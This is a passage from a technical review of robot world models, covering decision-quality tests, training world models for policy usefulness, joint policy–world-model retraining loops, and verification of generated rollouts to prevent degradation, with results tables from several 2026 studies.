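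Their tasks included kicking a ball in a gust of wind, pushing a block with a simulated arm, and pushing objects on a tabletop, the last both in simulation and on real video. The main world model was a small video generator with 28 million parameters. They report regret instead of success rates. A regret of 0 means the planner chose the best available action, and 1 means it did no better than a random choice.

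They controlled how well the data covered the useful actions by changing how often the recordings departed from a default action. The standard model's average regret was 0.13 when a quarter of the clips contained departures, and 0.69 when only 0.5% did.

Kim and colleagues trace planning errors to two quantities, the model's error and its support, meaning how well the recordings cover the actions under comparison. Their test estimates both. For a planner $\pi$ and an alternative action $b$, it calculates

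$$\text{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\rVert.$$

The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over $b$, averaged over scenes $x$. The second allows for model error by multiplying the error on held-out recordings, $\hat\varepsilon$, by a measure of support. Each $\hat\alpha$ compares how often a planner would take an action with how often the recordings contain it. For a planner that always takes one action, the size of $\hat\alpha$ is $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is that action's share of the recordings. This is 1.4 for an action in half the clips and 14 for an action in one clip out of 200, so the same model error counts ten times as much against the rarer action. The world model passes if no fixed alternative seems to beat the planner by more than a small tolerance.

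A version of the test for single decisions separated good decisions from bad ones in the simulated tabletop task. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Choosing the same share by the pixel accuracy of their videos selected worse decisions, with an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

The full method, CURE, uses the test to choose a remedy. If the data contain a few examples of a rare action, it gives those examples more weight in training. If the leading candidates are too close to separate and the data cover them well, it generates more rollouts. If the data contain almost no examples of an action, someone has to record more.

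Considering more candidate actions doesn't replace missing data. With departures in 5% of the clips, going from 16 candidates to 128 cut one reweighted model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18, but with departures in 0.5%, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. Adding 300 real clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips from where the model's uncertainty estimate was highest reduced it to 0.38. Like the COMBO experiment, this suggests that a model's own uncertainty estimate is a poor guide to what it hasn't learned.

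| Clips that depart from the default action | Standard model | Cautious choice using ten models | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The cautious method in the middle column scores each action by a pessimistic estimate from ten world models. It comes closest to CURE, whose advantage over it is modest, and both had the same 300 extra clips in the top row. However, running ten models takes a lot of compute when each one generates video.

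The real-video results are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. Nobody could go back and try the actions the robot hadn't taken, so a separate model scored them. The planner also chose one action for a whole video, whereas a policy that practises inside a world model makes many choices in a row and can combine several small errors.

### Training the world model to be useful

If sharp video doesn't lead to good decisions, developers could train the world model for something else. Kang and colleagues do this in DRILL. They judge a world model by how well a policy performs after learning from it:

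$$\theta^+(\phi) = \theta + \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta \hat J(\pi_\theta; W_\phi), \qquad \phi^* = \arg\max_\phi J(\pi_{\theta^+(\phi)}).$$

The policy has parameters $\theta$ and the world model $W_\phi$ has parameters $\phi$. The first equation is one practice step inside the world model, which produces an updated policy. The second selects the world model whose practice step gives the best policy, as measured by $J$ in the environment where the policy has to work. An exploitable error makes the world model score worse, because a policy that learned to rely on the error would fail in that environment.

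The more direct version, DRILL-IMG, calculates how a small change in the world model would alter the practice step and, through it, the policy's performance. Each update needs 30 attempts in the target environment. A less demanding version, DRILL-VWI, needs no such attempts. It keeps the usual pixel error but gives more weight to situations the policy often visits, actions that scored far from the group average, and predictions the model is confident about.

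All five target environments were simulators, and the table shows success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Method | LIBERO-Long | CALVIN | RoboCasa | Meta-World | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | 64% | 72% | 39% | 67% | 55% |
| RLVR-World | 71% | 75% | 43% | 73% | 62% |
| DRILL-VWI | 76% | 81% | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| DRILL-IMG | 81% | 83% | 56% | 79% | 63% |

DRILL-IMG averaged 13 points more than WMPO, although its next-frame pixel error was 17% higher. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, since giving WMPO more updates raised its LIBERO-Long score by at most one point. DRILL-VWI is the fairer comparison because, like WMPO, it used no attempts in the target simulators. It still gained 10 points.

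Pixel accuracy isn't harmful in itself. RLVR-World, which rewards a world model for correct predictions, had a lower pixel error than WMPO and produced better policies. Starting DRILL-IMG from an RLVR-World model gave the best average of all, 75.5%. But pixel error gives the table and the background as much weight as the few pixels that show whether the fingers have closed around the peach.

DRILL is harder to use on a physical robot, where every update of DRILL-IMG's world model would need 30 real attempts. Its world model is also not strictly fixed, since both versions keep adjusting it as the policy learns. DRILL-VWI gives negative weight to actions that scored below average, so training can make the model's predictions for those actions less accurate. That may help a policy find better actions, but a developer who wants to know what happens when the peach slips would need a different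 model.

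## Can a world model and a policy keep retraining each other without drifting?

Joint retraining lets developers correct the world model errors that a policy exploits, because they update the world model on recordings of that policy running on the robot. In 2026, several groups reported that success rates on physical robots rose over one or two rounds of practice and updates. None of them ran enough rounds to show that the improvement lasts. When another group repeated one of the procedures in a simulator, the policy got much worse.

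### One round of the loop

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, describe a simple version. They start with the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ and with Ctrl-World, an action-conditioned world model trained on DROID. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot, record every attempt and label it as a success or a failure.
2. Update the world model on all the attempts recorded so far, mixed with the original DROID recordings.
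3. Run the policy inside the updated world model, starting from images of real scenes.
4. Use a reward model, here a vision-language model that watches the generated video, to discard the rollouts that seem to fail.
5. Train the policy on the successful attempts, both real and generated, and return to step 1.

The tasks were stacking blocks, opening a book, erasing marks from a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. In each round, the robot made 50 attempts per task and the world model generated 500 more.

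In symbols, let $\phi_k$ be the world model's parameters in round $k$ and $\theta_k$ the policy's. A plus sign marks data that contain only successes. Then

$$\phi_{k+1} = \text{update}\big(\phi_k;\; D^{\text{real}}_{1..k} \cup D^{\text{DROID}}\big), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \text{update}\big(\theta_k;\; D^{\text{real}+}_{1..k} \cup D^{\text{gen}+}_k\big).$$

In VLAW, only the policy trains on generated data. The world model trains only on real recordings, and new recordings are added to the old ones rather than replacing them. VLAW therefore doesn't meet the strict condition for model collapse, which requires a generator to train on generated data.

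### What the robot adds

The world model's errors can influence its later training data by changing what the policy makes the robot do, but they can't change the outcome that the camera records. Suppose the world model generates a peach that sticks to the gripper, and the policy learns to hover beside the fruit. When the robot tries this, the peach stays in the bowl. The next update includes recordings of these failed attempts, and the more often the policy relies on the error, the more of these recordings there are.

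*World-VLA-Loop* reports a similar case. After the first round, a policy that was supposed to push a cube into a dustpan had learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, because the world model mispredicted the result of that movement. The researchers added recordings of the improved policy to the training data. The next world model predicted such cases better, and the policy trained in it pushed more precisely.

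Guo and colleagues tested how training on real attempts affected the world model by replaying recorded commands in it. They used 50 short clips in which the robot touched an object, 30 successes and 20 failures. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. After training on the policy's own attempts too, it did so for only one, but the number of successes it wrongly predicted as failures rose from two to four.

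It also matters which policy makes the attempts. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, so the "real" attempts come from a physics engine. They trained a first world model on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy for each suite of ten tasks. After the policy had practised in that world model, they recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and used them to update the world model once.

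| Attempts used to train the world model | Average success on two suites |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added less than 2 percentage points, while 1,000 by the improved policy added almost 7. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. The comparison between the last two rows is still fair because both use the same amount of data.

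### What can still drift

Real recordings correct the world model only in situations that the robot has reached. After each update, the policy changes and reaches new ones. To get a feel for the numbers, take the two error rates from the replayed clips. Suppose the world model turns 5% of failures into successes in situations covered by the policy's own attempts, and 55% in situations where it has seen only expert demonstrations. If practice moves a fifth of the failed attempts into situations of the second type, the overall rate rises from 5% to

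$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 55\% = 15\%.$$

Jiang and colleagues saw signs of such a shift. Before they updated the world model, the policy's success inside it could keep rising while its success in the simulator lagged behind. After the update, the two agreed more closely.

As a policy improves, it produces fewer failures to learn from. VLAW's robot made 250 attempts per round across the five tasks. At the reported success rates, the starting policy would fail in about 135 of them, the policy after one round in 64, and the policy after two rounds in 33. Keeping the old failures helps, but they show how an older policy failed. A rare new failure may not appear in the next 50 attempts at a task.

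The reward model can drift out of date in the same way. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on real attempts in the first round only, so in the second round it scored a policy whose attempts it had not been trained on. When success is rare, a larger share of the videos it accepts are also failures. In a check on 40 labelled videos, the reward model's yes-or-no answers accepted 15 of 22 successes but also 8 of 18 failures. If only 22% of the generated videos showed a success, which was the starting policy's success rate at drawing circles, about 70% of the accepted videos would be failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false successes.

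Both models can also forget older tasks while they learn new ones. Developers guard against this mainly by mixing in older data. VLAW does this with DROID data, but only for its world model. Its policy trains on successes from the five current tasks, and the reported tests don't show whether it can still do anything else that $\pi_{0.5}$ could do.

### Success after each round

VLAW and World-VLA-Loop each ran two rounds on physical robots. Guo and colleagues also trained a policy on successful real attempts alone, with the same number of attempts per round but no world model.

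| Method and task | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAW, average of five tasks | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Real attempts only, same five tasks | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| World-VLA-Loop, placing a cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| World-VLA-Loop, pushing a cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

VLAW gained about 41 points over two rounds. Most of that gain was possible without a world model, since the policy that learned only from the same number of real attempts gained 29. The generated rollouts account for the other 12 points or so, and with 250 trials behind each average, a gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. On drawing, the hardest task, VLAW reached 78% and the policy without generated data reached 56%.

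VLAW's failure rate fell from 54% to 26% after the first round and to 13% after the second. Each round removed about half of the remaining failures, although the second reduced the rate by fewer percentage points. Two rounds are too few to show whether a third would halve the failures again or the policy would stay at 13%.

The evidence from World-VLA-Loop is weaker because each score comes from only 30 trials. The researchers trained a VLA policy, OpenVLA-OFT, with reinforcement learning inside a world model that predicts both the video and the reward. They began with roughly 100 real recordings per task, about half successes and the rest near misses. They then added recordings of the policy from the first round, but don't say how many in their account of the experiment. Successes on the two tasks combined rose from 12 out of 60 to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The total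 gain is clearly more than chance, but the gain from the second round alone could be chance.

World-VLA-Loop also restarts both models every round. The new world model starts from a version pretrained on simulated tasks, and the new policy starts from the version that had only imitated demonstrations, so only the recordings carry over. Restarting prevents small errors in the models' parameters from building up over the rounds, but it requires repeating the training. It also means that the experiment doesn't test the effect of continually updating the same two models, as VLAW does.

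WoVR's physical tests compare only the starting and final policies. Average success over three tasks rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm, and from 16% to 29% on the less precise AgileX Piper. Jiang and colleagues start some generated rollouts shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so the world model doesn't have to generate the whole approach. This may account for part of the gain. Removing these later starts lowered average success on the two LIBERO suites from 82.5% to 79.7%, even with the world model's update still in place. *WoVR+* (2026) criticises earlier methods for mostly tackling one reliability problem at a time.

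### The re-run that fell to 14%

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated VLAW's procedure on a task in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, using the same world model, Ctrl-World, but a different policy, Qwen-OFT. The policy's success rate, measured over 100 test episodes at each stage, fell from 59% to 46% after the first round and to 14% after the second.

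The policy became less successful on one simulated task that involves rotating a QR code. This shows that fresh attempts outside the world model don't guarantee improvement, even when both models are updated on them. The result isn't evidence of model collapse, because Chen and colleagues don't report how the world model's own accuracy changed from round to round in this test. It also doesn't refute the original result, which came from a physical robot, five other tasks and another policy.

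Chen and colleagues examined the generated rollouts to explain the decline. Some made no progress on the task, and some appeared to make progress only because of visual faults, such as a vanishing gripper. Others looked fine but didn't match the policy's commands. In an example from another task, the world model showed the robot lifting a cup and pouring out its contents, but the same commands failed to pick up the cup in the simulator.

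The second problem is especially harmful in this type of loop. The reward model accepts the video because it shows a successful pour. The policy then learns to repeat the commands paired with that video, even though they don't lift the cup in reality. This makes the policy more likely to produce those commands in the next round, and if the world model still shows them succeeding, even more of them enter the training set. New recordings can break this cycle only if they correct the world model faster than the policy learns from the world model's errors.

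Chen and colleagues then replaced the reward model with one that scores progress towards the goal, and added a check of whether the motion in the video matches the commands. A pose estimator estimates each robot hand's rotation from the generated video, and software calculates the rotation the commands should have produced. The check combines the difference between the two with a measure of where the commands close the gripper, and rejects rollouts with a poor combined score. They also made expert demonstrations a third of the policy's training mix.

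They tested the revised loop on a different task, emptying a container into a bin. Each round used 30 attempts in the simulator and 3,000 generated rollouts. One version used Ctrl-World and the other used WorldSync, a world model they had trained on a wider range of actions, including unsuccessful ones.

| Simulated test | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAW re-run with Ctrl-World, rotating a QR code | 59% | 46% | 14% |
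| Revised loop with Ctrl-World, emptying a container | 52% | 54% | 57% |
| Revised loop with WorldSync, emptying a container | 52% | 57% | 65% |

The first two rows cover different tasks, and several parts of the procedure changed between them, so they don't prove that the screen stopped the decline. Chen and colleagues report no run without the screen on the second task, so the screen's own effect is unknown. Ctrl-World's gain of 5 points over 100 trials could also be due to chance.

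The screen divides each rollout's rotation error by the median error of the current batch, so it can find the worst videos in a batch but would miss a decline that affected all of them equally. If every video's rotation error doubled in a later round, the median would double too and the scores would stay the same. This weakness would matter more in a longer loop. A fixed limit on rotation error, in degrees, would detect the decline.

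The share of rollouts that passed both filters fell between rounds, from 15% to 11% with Ctrl-World and from 18% to 12% with WorldSync. A falling pass rate is a warning sign that is easy to track, but it doesn't show whether the world model, the policy or the filter is responsible.

Chen and colleagues also ran the revised loop on four tasks with physical robots, with 25 trials per task. The starting policies succeeded in 59 of the 100 trials in total. That rose to 78 with WorldSync and 61 with Ctrl-World. On collecting pens, successes fell from 18 to 16 with Ctrl-World. Only the cup-stacking task had a second round.

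These results suggest that a world model has to follow unusual commands accurately before joint retraining helps. They can't show how much of WorldSync's advantage comes from its design, because Ctrl-World had trained only on expert demonstrations before the loop began. In a separate test of how well generated motion follows commands, training Ctrl-World on the wider range of actions closed about 60% of its gap to WorldSync. That version of Ctrl-World would have been a fairer comparison in the policy tests.

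### Does updating the world model help?

WoVR's comparison isolated the effect of updating the world model, but only in simulation. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect on a physical robot by running the same loop with the world model frozen.

Developers can return a world model exactly to an earlier moment, which is nearly impossible with a physical scene. Rollback uses this to go back to a point partway through a recorded attempt and generate several alternative continuations. If one way of closing the gripper usually leads to success and another from the same moment usually doesn't, the policy learns to prefer the first. The robot keeps working while this search runs, and its successes and failures go into regular updates of the world model. As in VLAW, those updates never include generated video.

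In the frozen comparison, the robot had to pull blocks from a Jenga tower without knocking it over. The percentages come from 150 trials of each version.

| Version | Touched the right block | Removed it successfully | Average blocks removed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world model | 78.7% | 64.7% | 1.9 |
| Updated world model | 89.3% | 69.3% | 2.6 |

The difference in success is seven trials out of 150, which could easily be chance. The difference in touching the right block is 16 trials, which is harder to attribute to chance. The updated version also removed more blocks in a row, which fits the argument about unfamiliar situations because each removed block leaves a tower less like those in the original recordings. However, the table gives only averages for these runs, so it is hard to say how reliable that difference is.

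The frozen version still did much better than a policy trained only on demonstrations, which succeeded in 48.7% of trials. So most of Rollback's gain on this task didn't require updating the world model. Luo and colleagues had already fine-tuned that model on recordings of the task, and the training run lasted about eight hours with one robot. Updates may matter more in a longer run, where the policy can move further from the original data, but this experiment doesn't test that.

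### How many rounds, and tested on what?

None of these five studies reports success after more than two separate rounds. VLAW and World-VLA-Loop ran two, and WoVR updated its world model once. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds in simulation and on one physical task, and one round on the other physical tasks. Rollback updated its models continuously rather than in separate rounds, but its run was short.

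Two rounds are enough to reveal a rapid failure, such as the fall to 14%, but far too few to reveal a slow one. In the earlier calculation for a bell curve refitted to 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by only about 2% over two generations. A joint loop that lost rare behaviours at a similar rate would look stable in all of these experiments, and its average success could even rise.

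The tests also stay close to the training tasks. Guo and colleagues say they evaluated each policy 50 times per task because each round collects 50 attempts, which suggests that the attempts used to score one policy became training data for the next. These attempts score the current policy fairly, because it has not yet trained on them. But a loop scored only this way has no fixed test outside it, and its scores can't show whether the policy has got worse at tasks it isn't being trained on. Chen and colleagues tested every policy on the same 100 starting conditions in the simulator, separately from data collection, but those conditions still belonged to the task being trained.

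For a stronger test, developers would set aside physical tasks and objects before the first round and never use the results for training or for choosing between versions. After every round, they would test both the current policy and one trained on the same real attempts without generated data. If both policies got worse on the reserved tasks, ordinary forgetting would be the likely cause. If only the policy trained on generated data got worse, the world model would be the most likely cause.

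Such a test takes a lot of robot time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 90% to 80% on one reserved task, researchers would need about 200 trials before the loop and another 200 after it. VLAW collects 50 attempts per task in each round, so the 200 trials after the loop would equal four rounds of data collection on a new task.

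## Does checking generated data before training prevent degradation?

Checking generated data before training can prevent degradation in theory, and it has made the data more useful for training policies on physical robots. A verifier is any check that accepts or rejects data before training, such as a rule, a physics replay, a learned judge or a person. How well checking works depends on which errors the verifier can recognise. Watermarks and provenance records show where a clip came from, but they can't be used to check whether the objects in it behave correctly.

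### How good does a verifier have to be?

Suppose a world model generates 1,000 rollouts of a robot picking fruit, and 60% of them are valid, meaning that the same commands would have the same result on the real robot. A verifier accepts 90% of the valid rollouts and 20% of the invalid ones. It keeps 540 valid rollouts and 80 invalid ones, so the valid share rises from 60% to

$$\frac{540}{540 + 80} \approx 87\%.$$

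Filtering multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid rollouts by $\phi/\psi$, where $\phi$ is the share of valid rollouts that the verifier accepts and $\psi$ is the share of invalid rollouts that it accepts. Here $\phi/\psi$ is 4.5, so filtering raises the ratio from 1.5 to 6.75.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how many errors such a verifier can cope with. In their theory, a model learns to sort inputs into two classes from labels that another model generated, and a share $p$ of the labels is wrong. With unlimited data, the learner becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

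$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and gets every answer wrong if $p$ is above it. At $p_\star$, exactly half of the accepted labels are correct. Without a filter, that point is 50% errors. With the verifier in the example, it is about 82%.

This result is encouraging, but it relies on generous assumptions. It assumes that the inputs are real and only the labels are generated, whereas a world model also generates the scene. It also assumes that each example passes or fails the check independently of the others. Finally, with only two classes and unlimited data, a model can learn the correct classification as long as most of the labels are correct. A robot policy that learns a range of possible movements may instead reproduce some of the 13% of accepted rollouts that are invalid.

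In one simulation with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more.

Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on 200,000 matrices to predict their eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. An answer within 1% counted as correct. New models trained on 10 million of the network's unchecked answers did worse than the network itself. Checking the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. The researchers then weakened the verifier so that it accepted some wrong answers as well as every correct one. The new models outperformed the original network once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, when the verifier was accepting roughly half of the wrong answers.

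Feng and colleagues take this result as support for the theorem, but it matches only loosely. About 80% of the generator's answers were wrong, so under the formula the verifier must accept no more than a quarter of the wrong answers. Wrong numerical answers may do less damage than the theory predicts because they differ from one another and partly cancel. A robotics team whose world model always makes the same mistake would not get this benefit.

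### Can a model check its own output?

A model checking its own generated data would need no simulator or reviewer. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that errors grow exponentially in a training loop without enough real data. It also proves that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output with its own confidence scores, even if the loop contains no real data.

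Any such filter helps only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so that $\phi$ exceeds $\psi$, and this must remain true after each round of retraining. If a world model becomes more confident in the false prediction that a peach sticks to the gripper, the filter will start to select for that error.

The eigenvalue model's own probabilities were a poor way to select correct answers. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was correct 60% of the time. The candidate with the highest probability was correct only 19% of the time, slightly less often than when the model generated a single answer.

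Self-selection worked better on news summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset, used it to summarise all the articles, and kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. A model trained on these summaries outperformed the one that generated them. The researchers attribute this to new information in the additional articles and to the selected examples being easier to learn. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since the new information came from outside the model.

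In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod tested a different self-check by prompting language models to audit their own answers to multiple-choice questions. How well the audit measured confidence varied sharply with the task and the model, so a robotics team would have to test a self-check on labelled clips from its own world model before relying on it.

Like a low sampling temperature, a confidence filter can remove rare events from the training data, because keeping only probable rollouts discards realistic slips along with the glitches. *ForTIFAI* (2025) instead proposes a training method that ignores predictions the model is already very confident about, to counter the bias towards common outputs.

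### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

The main objection to verification is that a verifier doesn't help where it shares the generator's blind spots. If it accepts one kind of invalid rollout at the same rate as valid ones, then $\phi/\psi = 1$ for that kind, and filtering doesn't change the ratio of those invalid rollouts to valid ones.

Average acceptance rates can hide an error that filtering makes more common. Suppose that 60 of the 400 invalid rollouts in the first example show a peach sticking to the gripper, and that the verifier accepts 90% of these while still accepting 80 invalid rollouts in total. The sticking peach then appears in 54 of the 620 accepted rollouts, or almost 9%, up from 6% of the original 1,000. The overall share of invalid rollouts still falls from 40% to about 13%.

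A stronger model isn't necessarily a good verifier. In the summary experiment, Feng and colleagues also had Llama 3 select from Llama 2's output. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but its selection worked only about as well as random selection. The relative values of $p_\star$ had predicted this, so a team can learn more by measuring $\phi$ and $\psi$ on its own data than by comparing the models' capabilities.

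Over many rounds, a verifier's errors can replace the generator's. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a regression model that repeatedly retrains on its own output after a verifier has removed implausible examples. The verifier has its own idea of the right parameters, $\theta_c$, which may differ from the truth. With ever larger batches, the model converges to $\theta_c$. Without sampling noise, its distance from $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds satisfies

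$$\lVert\theta_k - \theta_c\rVert \le \rho^k\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_c\rVert, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

Suppose the best height for closing the fingers is 50 millimetres, the first model uses 45, and the verifier is biased towards 52. If each round removes 30% of the distance to 52, the model's error falls from 5 millimetres to 0.3 in four rounds. The model has passed the correct height by then, and its error grows towards 2 millimetres in later rounds. A team that stopped testing after the fourth round would think the loop had worked almost perfectly. A stricter verifier moves the model towards 52 faster, but the model still ends there.

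If the verifier is unbiased, the same theory predicts convergence to the truth without further real data. The verifier supplies the missing information, as Yi and colleagues showed with a generator of handwritten digits that started from 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its Fréchet inception distance was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the verifier had trained on those same 60,000 images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains, an early plateau or a decline, and retraining without a verifier severely degraded the generator.

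### Valid data with fewer hard cases

Even a perfect verifier can narrow the data. Suppose a world model generates 500 easy grasps, of a dry peach in the middle of the bowl, and 500 hard ones, of a wet peach against the rim. Of these, 90% of the easy rollouts and 20% of the hard ones are valid. A perfect filter keeps 450 easy rollouts and 100 hard ones, so the hard cases fall from half of the data to

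$$\frac{100}{450 + 100} \approx 18\%.$$

Every remaining rollout is correct, but a policy trained on them gets much less practice with wet peaches. If the loop repeats, each new world model generates the two cases in the proportions it was trained on, and each case's validity rate stays the same, then wet peaches fall to about 5% of the remaining rollouts after the second filtering and 1% after the third.

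One remedy is to set a quota for each type of case. A team could require 500 valid rollouts of each, which would take about 556 attempts at the easy grasp and 2,500 at the hard one. In their digit experiment, Yi and colleagues kept the most realistic 10% of the images of each digit so that the easily generated digits would not dominate. This protected the balance between digits, but within each digit the verifier still rejected a disproportionate share of the variants that were harder to generate.

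Quotas also require a more accurate verifier. With the imperfect verifier from the first example, 98% of the accepted easy rollouts would be valid, but only 53% of the accepted hard ones. The 80% error rate on hard cases is just below the 82% limit in Feng and colleagues' formula. Filling the quota would therefore add many false grasps to the part of the dataset that was meant to help. The team could use a stricter check for hard cases, or record those cases on the robot.

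A team also has to know which types to protect. A quota for slips won't keep wet-peach examples in the training data if all the accepted slips involve dry fruit. Quotas also can't help if the world model never generates a valid wet-peach grasp.

### Ways to check a robot rollout

Checks differ in what they compare the rollout with, which largely determines the errors they miss.

| Check | What it compares | What it can miss |
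|---|---|---|
| Physics replay | The commands with their result in a simulated copy of the scene | Errors in the simulator, or bad images with good commands |
| Robot replay | The commands with their result on the real robot | Bad images with good commands |
| Action consistency | The arm's movement in the video with the commands | A correct arm movement with the wrong result |
| Learned judge | The video with examples that people have labelled | Errors that look normal |
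| Touch signals | Predicted contact and force with the video and real sensor data | False contact that appears in both video and touch |
| Human review | The video with a person's expectations | Grip force, hidden contact and small offsets |

Replaying the commands on a robot provides the strongest evidence about them, but it brings back the operator, the resets and the wear that generated data was supposed to avoid. It also makes the generated clip partly redundant, because the team can record the replay and train on that instead. Replay makes more sense as an occasional audit of a check that takes less work.

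Human reviewers can also audit the verifier, though small samples leave a lot of doubt. If a reviewer finds ten invalid clips of wet peaches and the verifier has rejected all ten, the verifier could still be accepting up to 26% of such clips, at 95% confidence.

Combining checks helps most when they fail on different rollouts. Suppose two checks each have the acceptance rates from the first example and make mistakes independently. Each check then multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid rollouts by 4.5, and 97% of the rollouts that pass both are valid. If both checks make the same mistakes, adding the second doesn't change which rollouts are accepted.

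For robots, "valid" can also mean either that a clip is realistic or that the robot completes the task. Most filters reject a clip in which the peach slips and falls because the task failed, even though the clip may be realistic. Rejecting failures is reasonable when selecting demonstrations for a policy to copy, but it would harm the next world model, which needs accurate failures in its training data to stop depicting failed attempts as successful.

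### Real, unfiltered and verified data compared

In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested verification on five physical tasks: picking up a potato chip, picking up an egg, pressing a charger, operating a pull-back toy car and erasing a whiteboard. Their world model generates video from two cameras and signals from two touch sensors on the gripper. An inverse dynamics model then labels the accepted videos with actions.

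The visual verifier is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 900 generated videos with human labels. It judges each video on seven criteria, including whether objects keep their shape, whether solid things pass through each other and whether the robot follows the instruction. The touch verifier checks that contact occurs at the same time in the video and the touch signals, that the signals resemble real sensor readings, and that the force is plausible for the task.

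They trained four policies on 25 or 50 real demonstrations per task, alone or with an equal number of generated ones. They tested each policy 30 times per task, across ten new layouts. The scores below are averages over the five tasks, with partial credit on the whiteboard task.

| Policy | Real only | Real and unfiltered | Real and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 6.7% | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 19.7% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
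| $\mathcal{N}_0$-VTLA, uses touch | 31.3% | 33.3% | 51.7% |
| FTP-1, uses touch | 20.0% | 27.3% | 35.0% |
| Average | 19.4% | 22.9% | 33.8% |

Verified data beat unfiltered data in 19 of the 20 combinations of policy and task. Each average in the bottom row covers 600 trials, so the 11-point gap between verified and unfiltered data is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3.5-point gain from unfiltered data could be. Unfiltered data clearly hurt performance on some tasks. The score of $\pi_{0.5}$ on erasing the whiteboard fell from 22% to 2% with unfiltered data, but was 30% with verified data.

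The evidence for the touch checks is weaker. With $\mathcal{N}_0$-VTLA and the same amount of training data, the average score was 33.3% without a filter, 43.3% with the visual filter alone and 51.7% with both the visual and touch filters. Chance could explain the gain from adding the touch filter, since each version was tested in only 150 trials. Most of that gain came from the whiteboard and toy car tasks, and the score for picking up a chip didn't change.

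The verifiers produced these gains even though they make many mistakes. On 100 labelled videos, the visual verifier agreed with people on 75% of 700 judgments, compared with about 50% for guessing and 66% for GPT-6 Astra without this fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested the touch verifier on 460 valid recordings and a corrupted copy of each, made for example by adding false contact or removing real contact. It accepted 93% of the valid recordings and, calculating from its precision, about 35% of the corrupted ones, which gives a $\phi/\psi$ of about 2.6. This ratio could differ in use, because deliberate corruptions may be easier or harder to detect than the world model's own errors.

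The touch check can also miss errors, because one model generates both the video and the touch signals and is trained to make them agree. If the model generates a successful grasp where a real one would fail, it may also generate the matching pressure at the right moment.

In an audit of the action labels, the robot replayed commands inferred from 50 real recordings and completed the task 94% of the time. This shows that the labels are accurate for real video, but labels inferred from generated video could still be less accurate.

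### Replaying generated commands in a simulator

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) check the result of a grasp more directly in *Grounded-Dreamer*. Software uses a few photographs to rebuild the robot's workspace and the objects in a physics simulator. A script then collects 100 to 150 simulated trajectories per task, which the researchers use to fine-tune a video world model and an inverse dynamics model. An image editor turns new simulated layouts into realistic starting images, and the world model generates a video from each.

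The inverse dynamics model infers the commands, and the simulator replays them with the objects in the same starting positions. In one example, the video shows a successful grasp, but in the replay the gripper is in the wrong place and the task fails. The pipeline keeps only trajectories that succeed in the replay, where the average success rate was about 45%.

The researchers tested two policies on a real Franka arm, with 20 trials for each of seven tasks. These are the averages over all tasks.

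| Training data | Diffusion Policy | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 4% | 9% |
| Real only, 50 demonstrations per task | 54% | 64% |
| Generated, 100% verified | 43% | 55% |
| Generated, 80% verified | 33% | 42% |
| Generated, 50% verified | 21% | 24% |
| Generated, without masking | 1% | 4% |

The 100%, 80% and 50% are the shares of the training set that passed the replay check. The rest of each set is generated trajectories that the check classed as "sub-optimal". About 45% of the generated trajectories succeeded, so the 50% condition is close to training on unfiltered data. Both policies' success rates were roughly twice as high in the 100% condition as in the 50% condition.

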